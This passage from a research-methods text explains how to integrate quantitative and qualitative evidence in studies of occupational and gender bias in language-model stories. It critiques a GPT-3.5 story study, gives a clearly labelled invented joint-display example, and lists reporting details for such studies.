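Some studies collect both kinds of evidence but don't connect them closely enough to use one to explain the other. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, Talukdar and Salmani (2026) had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, write 360 "day in the life" stories about nine occupations. The prompts didn't mention gender and were submitted through connections in four countries. The researchers classified each story as male or female from its pronouns, names and descriptions. Construction workers were men in 38 of 40 stories and nurses were women in 36 of 40.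 These differences between occupations aren't visible in the overall result, in which 52% of the stories were about men.

In the second phase, the researchers surveyed 100 students at a Canadian university, mostly about AI in general. Of these, 89% agreed that AI can be biased, 41% reported experiencing such bias and 19% trusted AI to make ethical decisions. Only one question was about ChatGPT's results for occupations, and the paper doesn't explain what the students saw before answering. About a third found the results satisfactory.

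Women were less often satisfied than men (7 of 28, compared with 26 of 68). The paper's discussion calls this difference significant, but the methods section reports that it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With at least 14 comparisons, the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.0036 to be significant, and this one was 0.004.

Talukdar and Salmani conclude that gender bias remains largely invisible to everyday users. Their survey can't establish this, because nothing in the paper indicates that students read the stories and failed to notice the pattern. Students who were unsure whether they had experienced bias may have been thinking of other tasks, and by 2026 they had probably used newer models.

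The two phases support separate findings. GPT-3.5 tended to assign gender by occupation in these stories. The students, 71% of them men, knew about bias in AI and distrusted AI in important decisions. To connect the findings, researchers could give students ten of the stories about nurses and ten about construction workers, ask what they notice, and only then ask whether they object to it.

### Joint displays

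A joint display is a table that sets each numerical result beside the matching interview theme and the inference drawn from both. *Integrating Quantitative and Qualitative Results in Health Science Mixed Methods Research* (2015) examined 19 published examples and found that most either arranged statistics by theme or compared the two kinds of results side by side.

In this invented example, a model wrote stories about cleaners and lawyers. Half of the readers were cleaners themselves:

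| Numerical result | Theme from the interviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean sentiment: cleaners 0.81, lawyers 0.79 | Readers found both sets of stories warm | There is no sign of a gap in tone |
| Respect, from 1 to 5: cleaners 2.9, lawyers 4.1 | Cleaners in the stories are happy because someone thanks them | The warmth is part of what readers find condescending |
| Main character makes an important decision: cleaners 22%, lawyers 81% of stories | Nobody mentioned this | Readers may not notice the pattern in single stories and should see a set |
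| Respect in stories about cleaners: 2.3 from cleaners, 3.5 from other readers | Cleaners missed any sign of skill, while others liked seeing a cleaner as the hero | The two groups judge the stories by different standards |

The sentiment scores suggest equal treatment, while the respect ratings show a gap but not the reason for it. Together with the interviews, they support the more specific conclusion that the model writes warmly about cleaners but portrays them as passive and grateful, and that readers who are cleaners object to this more than other readers do.

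Researchers should base the table's rows on the written statement of harm before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick the quotations that match their numbers and leave out the rest. An empty cell, such as one for a pattern that nobody mentioned, is worth keeping because it shows what to ask next.

A display can also make two results look more contradictory than they are. In *The Impact of a Personal Cancer Diagnosis on the Psychological Health*, a study of young cancer survivors, anxiety and depression scores didn't differ significantly between the sexes, but in interviews, females more often described music or art therapy as a distraction, while males more often described avoidance. Both results can be true because the scores measured distress and the interviews concerned ways of coping with it.

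Filling in a table doesn't guarantee a useful conclusion. In *Generating meta-inferences for program improvement recommendations*, Monkman, Ratnapradipa and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers often stop once they have decided whether the results fit together, and argue that they should also draw recommendations from them. In the invented example, the developer could monitor stories about cleaners by counting who makes the decisions instead of measuring sentiment.

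### What to report

According to *From separate streams to confluence*, systematic reviews have found that fewer than 20% of mixed-method studies integrate their results meaningfully. The review *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning* found that 16 of 27 mixed-method studies reported only results that agreed. Readers of those 16 studies can't tell whether there were no conflicting results or the researchers didn't look for any.

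Krumsvik and Johansen describe an existing reporting guideline, GRAMMS, which asks researchers to justify combining methods, describe each method, and explain where they combined the results and what they learned from doing so. An updated version is still in development. A study of bias needs some further details:

| What to state | Why others need it |
|---|---|
| The harm claimed, and to whom | A sentiment gap may be poor evidence of condescension |
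| All prompts, with the model's version and settings | Wording and answer format can change the conclusion, as the studies cited in *BiAxisBias* (2026) found |
| The scorer's version and any cut-offs | A developer may retrain the scorer, which can change the results |
| How the researchers chose texts for scoring, rating and interviews | Ratings of extreme texts can't correct scores for ordinary ones |
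| Who the readers were, and what they saw and knew | Others can then judge whose view the ratings represent |
| Agreement within each group of readers | High overall agreement can hide a small group that consistently objects |
| Disagreements that remain, and the checks already tried | Others can test the explanations that are left |

Researchers studying the story assistant might report that sentiment scores were equal for older and younger characters, but that 9 of 12 older readers and 2 of 12 younger readers found the stories about older characters demeaning. If the interviews didn't reveal whether the younger readers missed the condescension or noticed it but didn't mind, the researchers should say so and publish the stories so that others can ask readers about this.
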